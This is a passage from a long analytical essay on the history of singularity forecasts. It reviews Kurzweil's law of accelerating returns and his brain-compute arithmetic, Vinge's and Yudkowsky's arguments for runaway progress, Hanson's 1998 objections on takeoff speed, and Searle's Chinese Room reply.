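He developed this claim over fifteen years. By his own later account, he ended *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) with the emergence of machines more intelligent than people, and found it hard to see beyond that point. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted brain-equivalent hardware in 2019 and human-level AI in 2029. Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) set out the theory at length, and a post to the extropians list early that year reproduced passages from the essay. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005),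 he predicted the singularity for 2045.

### From one technology to the next

Kurzweil regarded technology as a continuation of biological evolution. Under his law of accelerating returns, each stage of an evolutionary process produces better methods, which the next stage uses. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. Kurzweil pointed out in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) that computers were by then working out many details of their successors' design. Because each improvement makes the next one easier, computing power per dollar grows exponentially.

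No single technology can sustain exponential growth indefinitely. Kurzweil used the word "paradigm" for a general approach to a problem, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip. He accepted that each paradigm follows an S-curve, in which growth is slow at first, then rapid, and levels off as the approach nears its limits. Engineers then switch to another approach, and growth continues. He counted five paradigms in computing: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 American census, machines built from relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits.

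Kurzweil argued that the rate of growth in computing power also rises. As computers become a better buy, people spend more on them and on improving them, which adds a second exponential to the first. His evidence was a graph of the computing power that $1,000 had bought in 49 machines across the twentieth century. That power doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000. Moravec had found the same upward bend in his own graph.

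On this account, Moore's law describes only the fifth paradigm. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019, when the parts of a transistor would be a few atoms wide, and thought three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would come next. His own measure, calculations per dollar, can also rise through better chip design or parallel processing. He got from Moore's two-year doubling to his own yearly one by arguing, in Edge's *The Singularity*, that a chip with twice as many transistors also runs twice as fast, so its power quadruples every two years.

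Kurzweil applied the law to DNA sequencing, data storage and communications as well, and then to the whole history of life. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he argued that the time between important events gets shorter as evolution builds up order. Cells took billions of years to appear, *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands, and the World Wide Web spread within a decade. He estimated that the overall rate of technical progress was doubling every ten years, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. The figure follows if each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end:

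10 years × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

This claim is much weaker than the one about computers. Anyone can check how much computing power $1,000 buys, but there is no agreed unit for progress as a whole.

### The formula behind the dates

Kurzweil also gave the law a mathematical form, which he revised in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

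V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V.

Together these give ordinary exponential growth. He then let spending on computers, N, grow exponentially too, and assumed that new knowledge depends on the total amount of computing, N × V. The solution is a double exponential:

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) e^(c₄t)],

where c₃ and c₄ describe the growth of spending. The exponent is itself growing exponentially, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the 2001 version Kurzweil had made a slip and ended with an exponent that grows only as the square of time.

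Accelerating growth follows from the assumptions in Kurzweil's model, but the model gives no independent reason to accept them. If each discovery about computers is harder to make than the last, knowledge will grow more slowly than the equations require. Kurzweil considered the model conservative, because separate innovations multiply one another's effects and his equations only add them.

For actual dates he fitted a curve to the twentieth-century data:

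ops per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

According to this formula, $1,000 bought one calculation every 28 hours in 1900 and 2.5 billion calculations a second in 2000. The implied doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to fourteen months in 2000, eleven months in 2023 and eight months in 2045. The last two figures are extrapolations, and the later predicted dates depend on them.

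Growth of this kind never becomes infinite. Kurzweil considered equations that reach infinity at a finite date, such as dW/dt = W², and rejected them because matter and energy appear to be finite and the data fitted a double exponential. In the book's *Epilogue* (2005), he estimated that the universe could support about 10^90 calculations a second. He used "singularity" as a metaphor for change so fast that people with today's intelligence could not follow it.

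### Two hundred times Moravec's estimate

Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is a single multiplication:

10^11 neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 calculations a second = 2 × 10^16 ops.

Kurzweil's estimate of 2 × 10^16 operations per second is 200 times Moravec's 10^14. Both men assumed 100 trillion connections in the brain, but Kurzweil's total works out to 200 operations per connection per second, and Moravec's to one. Moravec estimated what a very efficient program would need, while Kurzweil counted the activity of every connection, as Bostrom did for his upper bound.

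A factor of 200 is between seven and eight doublings, so it delays the hardware by less than eight years if computing power doubles yearly and by about fifteen years if it doubles every two years. Kurzweil called his figure "conservatively high". He cited Moravec for the view that efficient simulations need about 1,000 times less computing than the neurons they replace. That reduction would lower his own estimate to 2 × 10^13, below Moravec's.

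In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil also tried to check whether neurons might be doing far more than he assumed. Experts in many fields seem to master 50,000 to 100,000 "chunks" of knowledge, such as the board positions a chess grandmaster recognises. Kurzweil guessed that a person's general knowledge is a thousand times larger, or about 100 million chunks. With 100 trillion connections, the brain would have a million for each chunk, while artificial neural networks could store a face or the shape of a letter with about a thousand. He concluded that the brain had enough connections to do what it does without additional computing inside its neurons. This conclusion depends on his guess about general knowledge, but he noted that it would hold even if the guess were a thousand times too low.

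Kurzweil's published estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain fell over time. In 2005 he put it at 10^16 operations per second for a simulation that reproduces what each brain region does, and 10^19 for one that reproduces the detailed behaviour of every neuron and connection. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) he used 10^14, matching Moravec's 1998 figure.

The year 2019 comes from a rougher comparison. In 1999 Kurzweil wrote that the most advanced computers were about a million times simpler than the human brain, "give or take one or two orders of magnitude". A million is almost exactly twenty doublings, so at one doubling a year computers would match the brain in 2019. His margin of error alone moves that date by three to seven years in either direction. With the 2001 formula he got 2023 for a $1,000 machine, though elsewhere in the same essay he wrote "around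 2020".

Kurzweil's later projections also assumed that circuits designed for neural-network calculations would cost at least 100 times less than ordinary processors for the same work. He estimated that this saving brought the projected date forward by about six years, from roughly 2029 to 2023. Moravec had been wary of relying on such specialized hardware.

### Ten more years for the software

Kurzweil wrote in 1999 that reaching the brain's capacity would "not automatically" give a machine the flexibility of human intelligence, because the machine's organisation and content, which he called the software of intelligence, mattered just as much. His formula covers the price of computing and has no separate term for software, so the ten years between 2019 and 2029 are a judgement about how long the software would take. By 2029, after ten more yearly doublings, $1,000 would buy the capacity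 of about a thousand brains, so the first human-level program could be very inefficient and still run on an affordable machine.

He saw several ways to get the software. Engineers could train large neural networks to understand language. He expected computers to read on their own by the second decade of the century, and they could then work through the world's books and journals. But he called copying the design of the brain the "most compelling" route.

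This required brain scans. Laboratories could already scan a frozen brain slice by slice, but not yet fast enough to cover a whole brain at the necessary resolution. Andreas Nowatzyk of Carnegie Mellon planned to scan a mouse's nervous system at a resolution finer than 200 nanometres. To scan living people, Kurzweil proposed nanobots, robots the size of blood cells or smaller. Billions of them would travel through the brain's capillaries, record the nearby neurons and connections, and send the data out by radio.

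Kurzweil did not think researchers would need to copy every connection in the brain. He estimated that a full description of one person's brain would take thousands of trillions of bytes, but that the genome's instructions for building a brain, with the repetition removed, fit into about 100 million bytes, roughly the size of Microsoft Word at the time. He therefore expected each region to repeat a fairly simple design many times, so scientists could work out what a region computes and write a program that does the same. Lloyd Watts had already done this for part of the hearing system, with software that located and identified sounds in real time. Uploading a particular person would require the details that this method leaves out.

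Kurzweil expected nanobots by around 2030, a year after his date for human-level AI, so meeting the 2029 date would require cruder scans or machines that learned by reading. In 2005 he argued that the knowledge would arrive in time because the resolution of brain scanning and the size of brain databases were both doubling about once a year, and working models followed soon after the data. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs this argument and identifies its main gap: Kurzweil showed that neuroscience was speeding up, but he did not work out how much of it human-level software would require, so the growth rate alone does not give a date. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen also disputed Kurzweil's view of how quickly understanding of the brain was growing.

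Kurzweil has worded the 2029 prediction in different ways. In 2005 he expected computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, which he took to indicate intelligence indistinguishable from a person's. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has also repeatedly claimed that by then an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do". Read literally, this is a much harder standard, since a machine can converse like a person without being able to repair a roof.

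### What was to happen in 2045

The 2045 date comes from comparing machines with the whole human race. In AI Impacts' reconstruction, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^17 ops in the early 2030s and the world to spend a trillion dollars a year on computers. That is a billion purchases of $1,000:

10^9 × 10^17 = 10^26 ops of new capacity each year.

Kurzweil estimated the capacity of all human brains at 10^26 ops, or 10 billion brains at 10^16 ops each. He expected manufacturers to add that much computing capacity every year from the early 2030s, but he did not consider this change profound enough to be the singularity. He set the threshold at the point when a year's production would exceed all human intelligence of 2005 a billion times over. He expected to reach it by the mid-2040s, when $1,000 would buy 10^26 ops.

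AI Impacts objected that he gave no clear reason for choosing a billion. If each year's new machines already equal the human race in the early 2030s, it is hard to see why the great disruption would come a decade or more later. The calculation also compares all existing brains with one year's production of computers rather than with all computers in use, but this makes little difference if computers last only a few years.

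A larger difficulty is the rate of growth. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 ops takes thirty doublings, or about one every six months between the early 2030s and 2045. Kurzweil's own formula gives slower growth, and in the appendix to the same book he dated the milestone to 2049. With one doubling a year, it would take until the early 2060s. Growth would have to keep speeding up for forty years to meet the 2045 date, while the 2019 date required only the yearly doublings that Kurzweil believed he was already seeing.

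### The same dates on a slower curve

In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil kept both dates. He predicted that an AI would pass a valid Turing test in 2029, under the rules of his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. He took passing to mean that the machine had mastered language and common sense as people have. He added that it would have to hide some of its abilities, since instantly solving any mathematics problem would reveal that it was a machine. He expected that in the 2030s people would begin connecting the outer layers of their brains to computers in the cloud. By 2045 this would expand their minds "many millions-fold", and he now used "singularity" for this merger of brains and computers.

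He also gave a different account of the software, crediting the recent advances mostly to neural networks with many layers, an approach that had lacked enough computing power and training examples for decades. AI experts surveyed in 2018 had predicted human-level AI around 2060. By May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting website Metaculus matched his prediction of 2029. It later moved as early as 2026, and he joked that this put him in the "slow-timelines camp".

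His account of the hardware trend had changed more than his dates. In 2001 he had stressed that his data curved upward on a logarithmic graph because growth was speeding up. In 2024 he described the record from 1939 to 2023 as "a roughly straight line", which means a nearly constant growth rate. He gave the current doubling time as about sixteen months, longer than the one year he had claimed in 2001. By his figures, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005. His old formula predicts a rise of about 220,000 times over the same period, roughly twenty times too much.

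His new figures still show some acceleration, but far less than the formula requires. They imply an average doubling time of about twenty months between 1959 and 2005, and sixteen months after that. The table shows when $1,000 would buy enough computing power to match each estimate of the brain's, first by the formula and then if computing power per dollar doubled every sixteen months from the formula's value for 2000.

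| Computing power of the brain | Kurzweil's formula | Doubling every 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 ops (Moravec in 1998, Kurzweil in 2024) | 2017 | 2020 |
| 10^16 ops (Kurzweil in 2005) | 2023 | 2029 |
| 2 × 10^16 ops (Kurzweil in 2001) | 2024 | 2031 |
| 10^19 ops (every neuron in detail) | 2032 | 2043 |

Kurzweil's lower estimate of the brain's computing power more than makes up for the slower growth of computers in his 2029 prediction. It doesn't do the same for the 2045 date, because the thirty doublings he needed after the early 2030s would take forty years at sixteen months each.

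### S-curves and chosen milestones

Theodore Modis, who studies patterns of growth, has been the law's most persistent critic. In *The Singularity Myth* (2005), he called Kurzweil's book one of the most serious publications on the subject but said it lacked scientific rigour because Kurzweil had not defined his terms precisely, checked his data carefully or estimated his uncertainties.

Modis (2011) mainly argued, in *There Will Be No Singularity*, that every exponential in a real growth process is the early part of an S-curve. Kurzweil often wrote that the world was entering the "knee" of the exponential, where growth starts to look explosive. Modis calculated that this knee can come no later than about 13% of the way to the S-curve's ceiling. At that point the S-curve has fallen 13% below the exponential it first resembled, and the ceiling is only about eight times higher. Modis therefore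 allowed for only about one more order of magnitude of growth in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*. He also reported that American GDP was no longer growing exponentially.

A true exponential has no knee, because it has the same shape everywhere and where it seems to shoot upwards depends on the scale of the graph. Modis was right to attack the idea, but his own limit of one more order of magnitude of growth depends on it too, because he needed to know where on the S-curve the world stood. His limit has failed for computing. Kurzweil had placed the knee around the start of the century, and by Kurzweil's figures computing power per dollar has since grown more than a thousand times beyond the tenfold increase that Modis's limit allowed.

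The historical evidence is more open to dispute. Modis had compiled a list of milestones in the history of the universe from thirteen sources, one of them his own, and Kurzweil plotted them as evidence of acceleration. Modis fitted an S-curve to the same milestones and concluded that the rate of change had peaked around 1990, according to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*. If the same list supports both readings, it cannot decide between them. People also remember recent events in more detail than distant ones, so milestones look closer together towards the present whoever draws up the list. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* similarly objects that Kurzweil left out many technologies that have not improved exponentially.

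In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess thought the law of accelerating returns led to absurdity if taken literally. His example was Kurzweil's statement that progress would double in fourteen years, then again in seven, and so on. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. Kurzweil's formula does not give this result, because its doubling times shrink much more slowly, but his popular descriptions can be read that way.

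Kurzweil had answered the S-curve objection in advance. Critics compared technology to rabbits in Australia, which multiply until they run out of food and space. He agreed that this happens to each paradigm, but argued that in computing a new paradigm had replaced the old one at least four times. He also argued that the whole series drew on almost unlimited resources, namely the growing power of the tools themselves and the variety of human ingenuity and market conditions. He thought matter and energy would eventually set a limit, but not in this century.

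Four successful switches are some evidence that a fifth will come, but not that it will come on time. Each new technology could also start later or improve more slowly than the last, and the trend would then flatten long before it reached any physical limit. Kurzweil's forecast depended on prompt switches for forty years. By his own figures, growth after 2005 fell well short of his curve, even though the trend did not collapse.

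## Vinge, Yudkowsky and Hanson: what would follow human-level AI, and how fast

Kurzweil expected the singularity sixteen years after human-level AI. Vinge thought the world might change completely within a month or two of the first superhuman intelligence, or even within a day or two. They disagreed about how much faster machines would improve once machines were doing the research. Vinge and Yudkowsky expected an enormous acceleration. Hanson, the economist who had questioned Moravec's link between hardware and progress, thought nobody had given a good reason to expect one.

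### Vinge's thirty years

In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls his opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The 1993 essay, written for a NASA symposium, also described routes to superhuman intelligence besides AI. A large computer network might "wake up", together with its users. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain.

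All the routes except biology depend on better hardware, and Vinge based his thirty-year forecast largely on the steady progress of computers. He reported on a workshop held by the company Thinking Machines in August 1992 rather than estimating the brain's computing power himself. Most participants accepted Moravec's view that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. Some thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. Closing a gap that large takes about 33 doublings, or fifty years at eighteen months each, so the hardware would arrive in the 2040s, too late for Vinge's forecast.

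Vinge also expected the software to need many false starts and experiments, so he thought self-aware machines would probably not appear until computers were substantially more powerful than the brain. He considered intelligence amplification, his name for the routes through networks and interfaces, much easier than AI because people already have working minds to build on. He believed someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

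Vinge used an analogy with evolution to argue that rapid change would follow. Natural selection tests a new design by letting animals live or die. People can imagine what would happen and discard bad ideas without trying them, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that computers running such simulations faster still would speed up progress by a similar leap, and that part of that progress would be the creation of even more intelligent machines.

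Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running at high speed, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even after a thousand years of thinking. The distinction is a problem for his analogy about faster simulation, because speed gives only the weak kind, and his most dramatic predictions concern the strong kind.

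In *The Technological Singularity*, notes for a talk, Vinge (2010) repeated his earlier window of 2005 to 2030 and called the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the relatively near future.

### Yudkowsky's halving series

Yudkowsky (1996) announced an essay called *Staring Into The Singularity* in a post to the extropians list titled *Sites*. The essay's "Interim Meaning Of Life" was to get to the singularity as fast as possible. It also contained a short calculation that made Vinge's runaway progress look almost inevitable.

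Suppose that researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and that human-equivalent AIs then take over the research. They need two years for the first doubling. Now they think twice as fast, so they fit the next two years' worth of work into one calendar year, and the one after that into six months:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

After t years, computers are 4/(4 − t) times as fast as at the start. That makes them twice as fast after two years, four times as fast after three, and infinitely fast after four. After ten doublings, less than a day and a half of the four years would remain. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had published a similar argument in 1985. Kurzweil also considered this kind of growth and rejected it.

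The series requires every doubling to take the same amount of thinking. If each doubling takes more thinking than the last, the outcome can be very different, as the table shows.

| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Length of the first four doublings, in years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | Infinite speed after 4 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | Infinite speed after 8 years |
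| Twice as much | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Steady exponential growth |
| Three times as much | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | Growth slows down |

The researchers must also be able to speed up everything they do. If it takes six months to build a factory and make the chips for each new generation of computers, no doubling can take less than six months, however fast the designers think. Growth would then be very rapid but never infinite.

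In November 1996, Eugene Leitl, another subscriber, disputed Yudkowsky's starting point, the claim that computing power doubles every two years. "Not true," he replied, pointing out that the speed at which processors could fetch data from memory was hardly rising. He expected one jump when machines with many processors became common, and then a wait for nanotechnology.

### From 2035 to 2005

The series' starting year depended on the figures Yudkowsky used. In the passage Hanson later quoted, computers reach human equivalence around 2035 "at the old rate of progress". The blogger Papworth copied out a version in which Yudkowsky calculated 2021 from the current speed of computers, their doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power, and added that he would like to do it sooner.

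By 1998 Yudkowsky had largely stopped relying on hardware trends. He wrote that Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 was exactly his own guess, though he would not be surprised if the singularity came the next day. He had T-shirts that read "Singularity 2005", but he called the date a target rather than a prediction. In September he told the list that, with as much computing power as a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could build an intelligence with superhuman scientific ability within five years. He expected the singularity to follow between an hour and a year later. With a substantial fraction of the internet's existing computers instead, he thought he would need about ten years. He based these estimates on confidence in his own ability to do it.

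In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) set a target of 2010 and called 2005 preferable, but said that this was "not the most likely date". He was in a hurry because he feared that weapons built with nanotechnology could destroy humanity unless a superhuman AI existed first to prevent it. In *SITE*, the New Year's Day post announcing the plan, Yudkowsky (2000) gave 2010 on the condition that work started soon.

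Yudkowsky's plan was to write a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself, then use its improved intelligence to redesign itself again. His best existing example was Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, which had shown promise at playing games and designing circuits. He proposed to start with AI that finds errors in software. He argued that people have a part of the brain for seeing but none for reading code, so a program with a built-in sense for code could help them a great deal. He expected companies to pay for such tools and volunteers to improve them. After he and others founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, he added a note that much of the plan was obsolete, because a private team might be able to build a seed AI with fewer resources.

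In early 2001 a subscriber joked that 2008, the year then under discussion, would come before he had paid off his mortgage. The reply, apparently by Yudkowsky, advised him not to count on escaping the mortgage because the predicted range still ran to 2020, but said 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far beyond" the expected date. Over about four years, Yudkowsky had moved his predicted dates earlier as he put less weight on the price of computers and more on a design that nobody had yet built.

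### The discussion of 1998

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson complained that people discussing the singularity ranged too widely to examine any one claim. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, including Moravec, Minsky, Drexler and I. J. Good, but not Kurzweil. Thirteen people sent comments and Vinge answered them. A two-week debate on the extropians list began on 6 September 1998.

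Bostrom, one of the thirteen, found three separate claims in the word "singularity": that superintelligence will exist, that progress will become extremely fast ("Verticality"), and that nobody can predict what comes afterwards ("Unpredictability"). Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether all of them belonged to the definition. It was therefore unclear whether there would have been a singularity if the first two came true and the third did not.

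Bostrom doubted the third claim. He argued that if nobody could foresee any consequences, nobody would have a reason to try to make the singularity turn out well. He thought people could predict, for example, that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also expected it to keep the values its makers gave it, unless they blundered, so anyone who knew those values could work out something about the world it would create. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that prediction does not require certainty. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody knew for sure that Clinton would beat Dole, but the evidence made it very probable.

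Vinge had compared people trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson answered that goldfish fail because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and have sciences of the mind to draw on. In a selection of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Finney was willing to accept a comparison with insects, but argued that people might still make some simple, correct predictions about superhuman minds. A butterfly avoids large animals, including people, and this works well enough without any grasp of human thought.

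Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. In earlier conversations, most critics had doubted that machines would ever reach human-level intelligence, and he found it interesting that this group mostly attacked his claim about unknowability. He settled on the milder claim that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. Hanson was mostly satisfied and turned to the question of speed.

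### Hanson's case against a sudden change

Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, a post of 7 September, observed that most thoughtful people would accept that humanity's descendants could achieve almost anything over the next billion years. Vinge expected changes on that scale within a few years of the first superhuman AI, which he expected within a few decades. Hanson considered Vinge's claim radical because of this difference in timing, and thought Vinge had supported it only with the analogy about simulation. Hanson paraphrased the analogy as a claim that the rate of progress rises with the speed of the processors involved.

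Hanson saw two problems with Vinge's claim that faster processors would speed up progress, if progress is measured by economic growth. Growth had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years even though human brains, the processors at the time, ran no faster. Over the last century, computers became enormously faster, but growth hardly changed. Even if faster processors did speed up progress, Vinge would still have to say by how much.

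Finney answered that many things affect progress, so past growth without faster processors does not mean that powerful computers would add nothing. Computers allow larger and more detailed simulations than a human mind can manage, and their effect might appear only above a threshold that existing machines had not reached. This is a fair reply to both objections, but it makes Vinge's claim hard to test in advance, since any lack of faster growth can be explained by saying that computers are still below the threshold.

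Finney suggested comparing the total power of all computers with that of all brains. If computing kept growing, machines would provide most of the total within a few decades, and later thousands or millions of times as much as people. If their problem-solving methods were as good as human ones, they might then increase the world's ability to solve problems by a similar factor. Hanson found this plausible but calculated that, at existing rates, it meant a doubling every two years. He was not sure this was fast enough for what Vinge had in mind, though growth of about 41% a year would still be extraordinary by economic standards.

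Finney also thought that new ideas might come out of laboratories faster than society could absorb them, which could divide the people who pushed ahead from those who held back. Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than anyone could put into practice, and that the speed at which people absorb change had long limited growth.

In his invited comment, Hanson had also argued against the idea that a mind could keep making itself smarter at an increasing rate. Some people imagined an engineer that makes itself 1% smarter, then repeats the task a little faster, and so on without end. Hanson objected that this assumes the task never gets harder, whereas people usually make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and further years of schooling eventually add less. Factory workers improve quickly at first and then more slowly. Average IQ scores had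 risen at a steady rate for a century, and decades of better design software had made engineers more capable without accelerating Moore's law, because their design problems had also become harder.

Hanson also argued that if a faster computer makes some kinds of production cheaper, output jumps once, but the jump does not raise the growth rate afterwards. World output might grow faster as the economy gets larger, but this had been happening for millennia and gave no reason to expect growth to accelerate more than it had historically.

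### The argument over Moore's law

On 18 September Hanson turned to Yudkowsky's halving series, which he called the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. He was unsure whether the speed of improvement was supposed to depend on the thinking power of all humanity or only of computer designers, and he found problems with both readings. Humanity had grown for a very long time without improving computers at all, and it had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in the doubling time. The number of computer designers had also risen over the previous half-century without a proportional drop in the doubling time, and he did not expect that hiring twice as many the next year would halve it.

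Hanson had no figures for the number of designers and asked whether anyone else did. His point about population is open to dispute, because the doubling time in Kurzweil's 2001 data did shorten over the century. That shortening may be a coincidence, though, and Kurzweil's later figures show much less acceleration.

Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the series to illustrate positive feedback. He did not consider it plausible, since it assumed that the old doubling time would continue and that AIs would have exactly human abilities. He called it pessimistic because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. He argued that once technology can enhance intelligence, the rate of progress depends on the progress already made, and past human growth is no longer a guide.

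Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen, thought the feedback had already begun. Engineers use one generation of chips to design the next, and they probably could not have designed the chips of 1998 in two years without the earlier ones. People also spend most of their brainpower on seeing, talking and dealing with office politics, so comparing all computers with all brains is a poor guide to chip design. Sullivan expected computers to take over more of the design work, but he saw no reason for this to make growth explosive instead of exponential.

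This is the best evidence for Hanson's side. If computers had been helping to design computers for decades and growth had stayed roughly exponential, design problems had been getting harder about as fast as the tools improved. Yudkowsky could answer that people were still doing the creative part and had not become any faster at it, whereas his series begins only when machines do all the work.

Max More accepted that human-level AI would come and that engineers could easily make it run faster, but he doubted that it would then quickly raise its own intelligence. He argued that human scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to raise it. Very fast minds would still have to wait for the results of experiments. More also thought that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of slower people and companies to change anything. Businesses had used computers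 for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", with improvements in intelligence that might take years, decades or even centuries.

Vinge still expected a very fast transition, though he hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer. He worried especially about two countries racing to build a military superintelligence. If each was convinced that the first to succeed would win permanently, both would take larger and larger risks in the final hours.

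### Vinge's ranking of outcomes

Vinge used "hard takeoff" for a sudden transition and "soft takeoff" for a gradual one. On 15 September he ranked the possibilities by likelihood, but said it would be "really foolish" to bet on them. He put a very hard takeoff first, arising from networks of many small processors. He ranked no singularity at all second, because programmers would never learn to manage the complexity of large software systems. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", the idea that people and their machines were merging into a single larger organism, which he thought would happen gently.

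Vinge called the second outcome "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". In it, the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power, so going from a thousand times today's hardware to a million times would only double what the software could do. He did not claim that this rule was true, and he admitted that he had no way to measure the effectiveness of software. Alexander Chislenko had similarly argued in his comment that if programmers can model a small insect today, a million times more memory and speed will by themselves produce only "a lot of very fast insects".

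Vinge suggested how people might tell which way things were going. If programmers went on building large systems step by step, so that every part behaved predictably, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they began using biological methods whose results nobody could fully predict, the singularity was likely. Lasting technological unemployment would be another sign of it. Vinge returned to the possibility of failure in a 2007 talk titled *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*

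On 16 September Hanson gave up on getting a testable claim and conceded ("O.K. Uncle") that he had been wrong to think Vinge had a specific analysis in mind. As far as he could tell, Vinge's concept meant only that big changes would come with superhuman intelligence, and Vinge would not defend his opinions about how soon or how fast. Yudkowsky had already offered to supply an analysis in Vinge's place, but Hanson thought Yudkowsky's assumptions were too unusual to represent Vinge's.

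Hanson had proposed betting markets to settle disputes like this. Traders would buy and sell contracts that pay out if a stated event happens by a stated date, and the price would show how likely they thought the event was. For such a market to work, a judge must be able to tell whether the event has happened. Vinge had supplied the dates, 2005 and 2030, but no agreed test for greater-than-human intelligence.

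### Uploads as the first fast minds

Hanson did expect great changes. He had argued in 1994 that uploads might come before human-designed AI, and in 1998 he thought that uploaded and sped-up people would probably begin to appear within a century. He expected the first easy modifications to these minds to bring bursts of economic growth. Reproduction would bring another burst, because an upload is a file that anyone with a computer can copy, while the human workforce grows only as fast as people have and raise children. He thought this would speed up growth even if minds did not become ever more intelligent.

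Bostrom treated uploading as a fallback. He expected nanotechnology to provide more than enough computing power, after which programmers would create superintelligence directly, perhaps within a few years. If the software turned out to be very hard to write, the first weak superintelligences might be high-speed uploads of outstanding people. If neither method worked, the singularity would be delayed.

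Vinge liked uploading because it avoids most arguments that human-level AI is impossible. But speeding up a copied brain would produce only weak superhumanity. Uploads could therefore transform the economy, as Hanson expected, without creating the new kinds of mind that Vinge considered the essence of the singularity.

### The later argument about returns

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about self-improving AI again in 2008, in a long exchange that included Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* and Hanson's *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans*. By then Yudkowsky had moved away from the arithmetic of his first essay and was concerned with an AI that rewrites its own program, which would not need faster chips to improve. He later wrote on his website that the kind of singularity he worked on "has little to do with Moore's Law".

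Salamon (2011), writing for the Singularity Institute, used economic history to challenge the expectation of gradual change. After the invention of farming, the world economy took two centuries to add as much output as it now adds every ninety minutes. This comparison exaggerates the change in growth rates, because a larger economy adds a fixed amount of output sooner even at the same percentage growth rate. Salamon accepted that past accelerations do not show that AI will bring another, but they do show that technology may not keep its present pace after human-level AI. Her conclusion is still compatible with Hanson's, since he also expected new kinds of minds to bring bursts of growth.

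In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky acknowledged that very few people had tried to treat Good's intelligence explosion formally. He said the key question was the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence an AI gains when it uses its existing intelligence to improve itself. Hanson had raised the same question in 1998 with his example of an engineer who becomes 1% smarter. In the halving series, the answer depends on whether each doubling of speed takes more or less than twice as much work as the one before.

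## Critics who denied that faster computers would bring minds

Some critics doubted that cheap computing would lead to minds, for reasons that have different consequences for the predicted dates. John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, held that a computer running a program understands nothing, however fast it runs. His Berkeley colleague Hubert Dreyfus argued that human skill does not consist of following rules. The virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier and Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen expected software to lag far behind hardware. By contrast, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, accepted the forecasts and found them frightening.

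### Searle's Chinese Room

In April 1999 Searle reviewed *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for *The New York Review of Books*, relying on a thought experiment from 1980. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he intended it to show conclusively that digital computers cannot understand language or think. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of instructions for handling Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he uses the book to choose which symbols to pass back. If the instructions are good enough, his answers read like a native speaker's, but he still does not understand Chinese. Searle argued that a computer following the same instructions does not understand Chinese either, because it has nothing that the man lacks.

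In answer to Kurzweil, Searle adapted his Chinese room thought experiment to chess. A man who cannot play chess could win games by looking up symbols that mean nothing to him in a good enough book. Searle thought that Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in much the same way, and wrote that the real contest was between Kasparov and a team of engineers.

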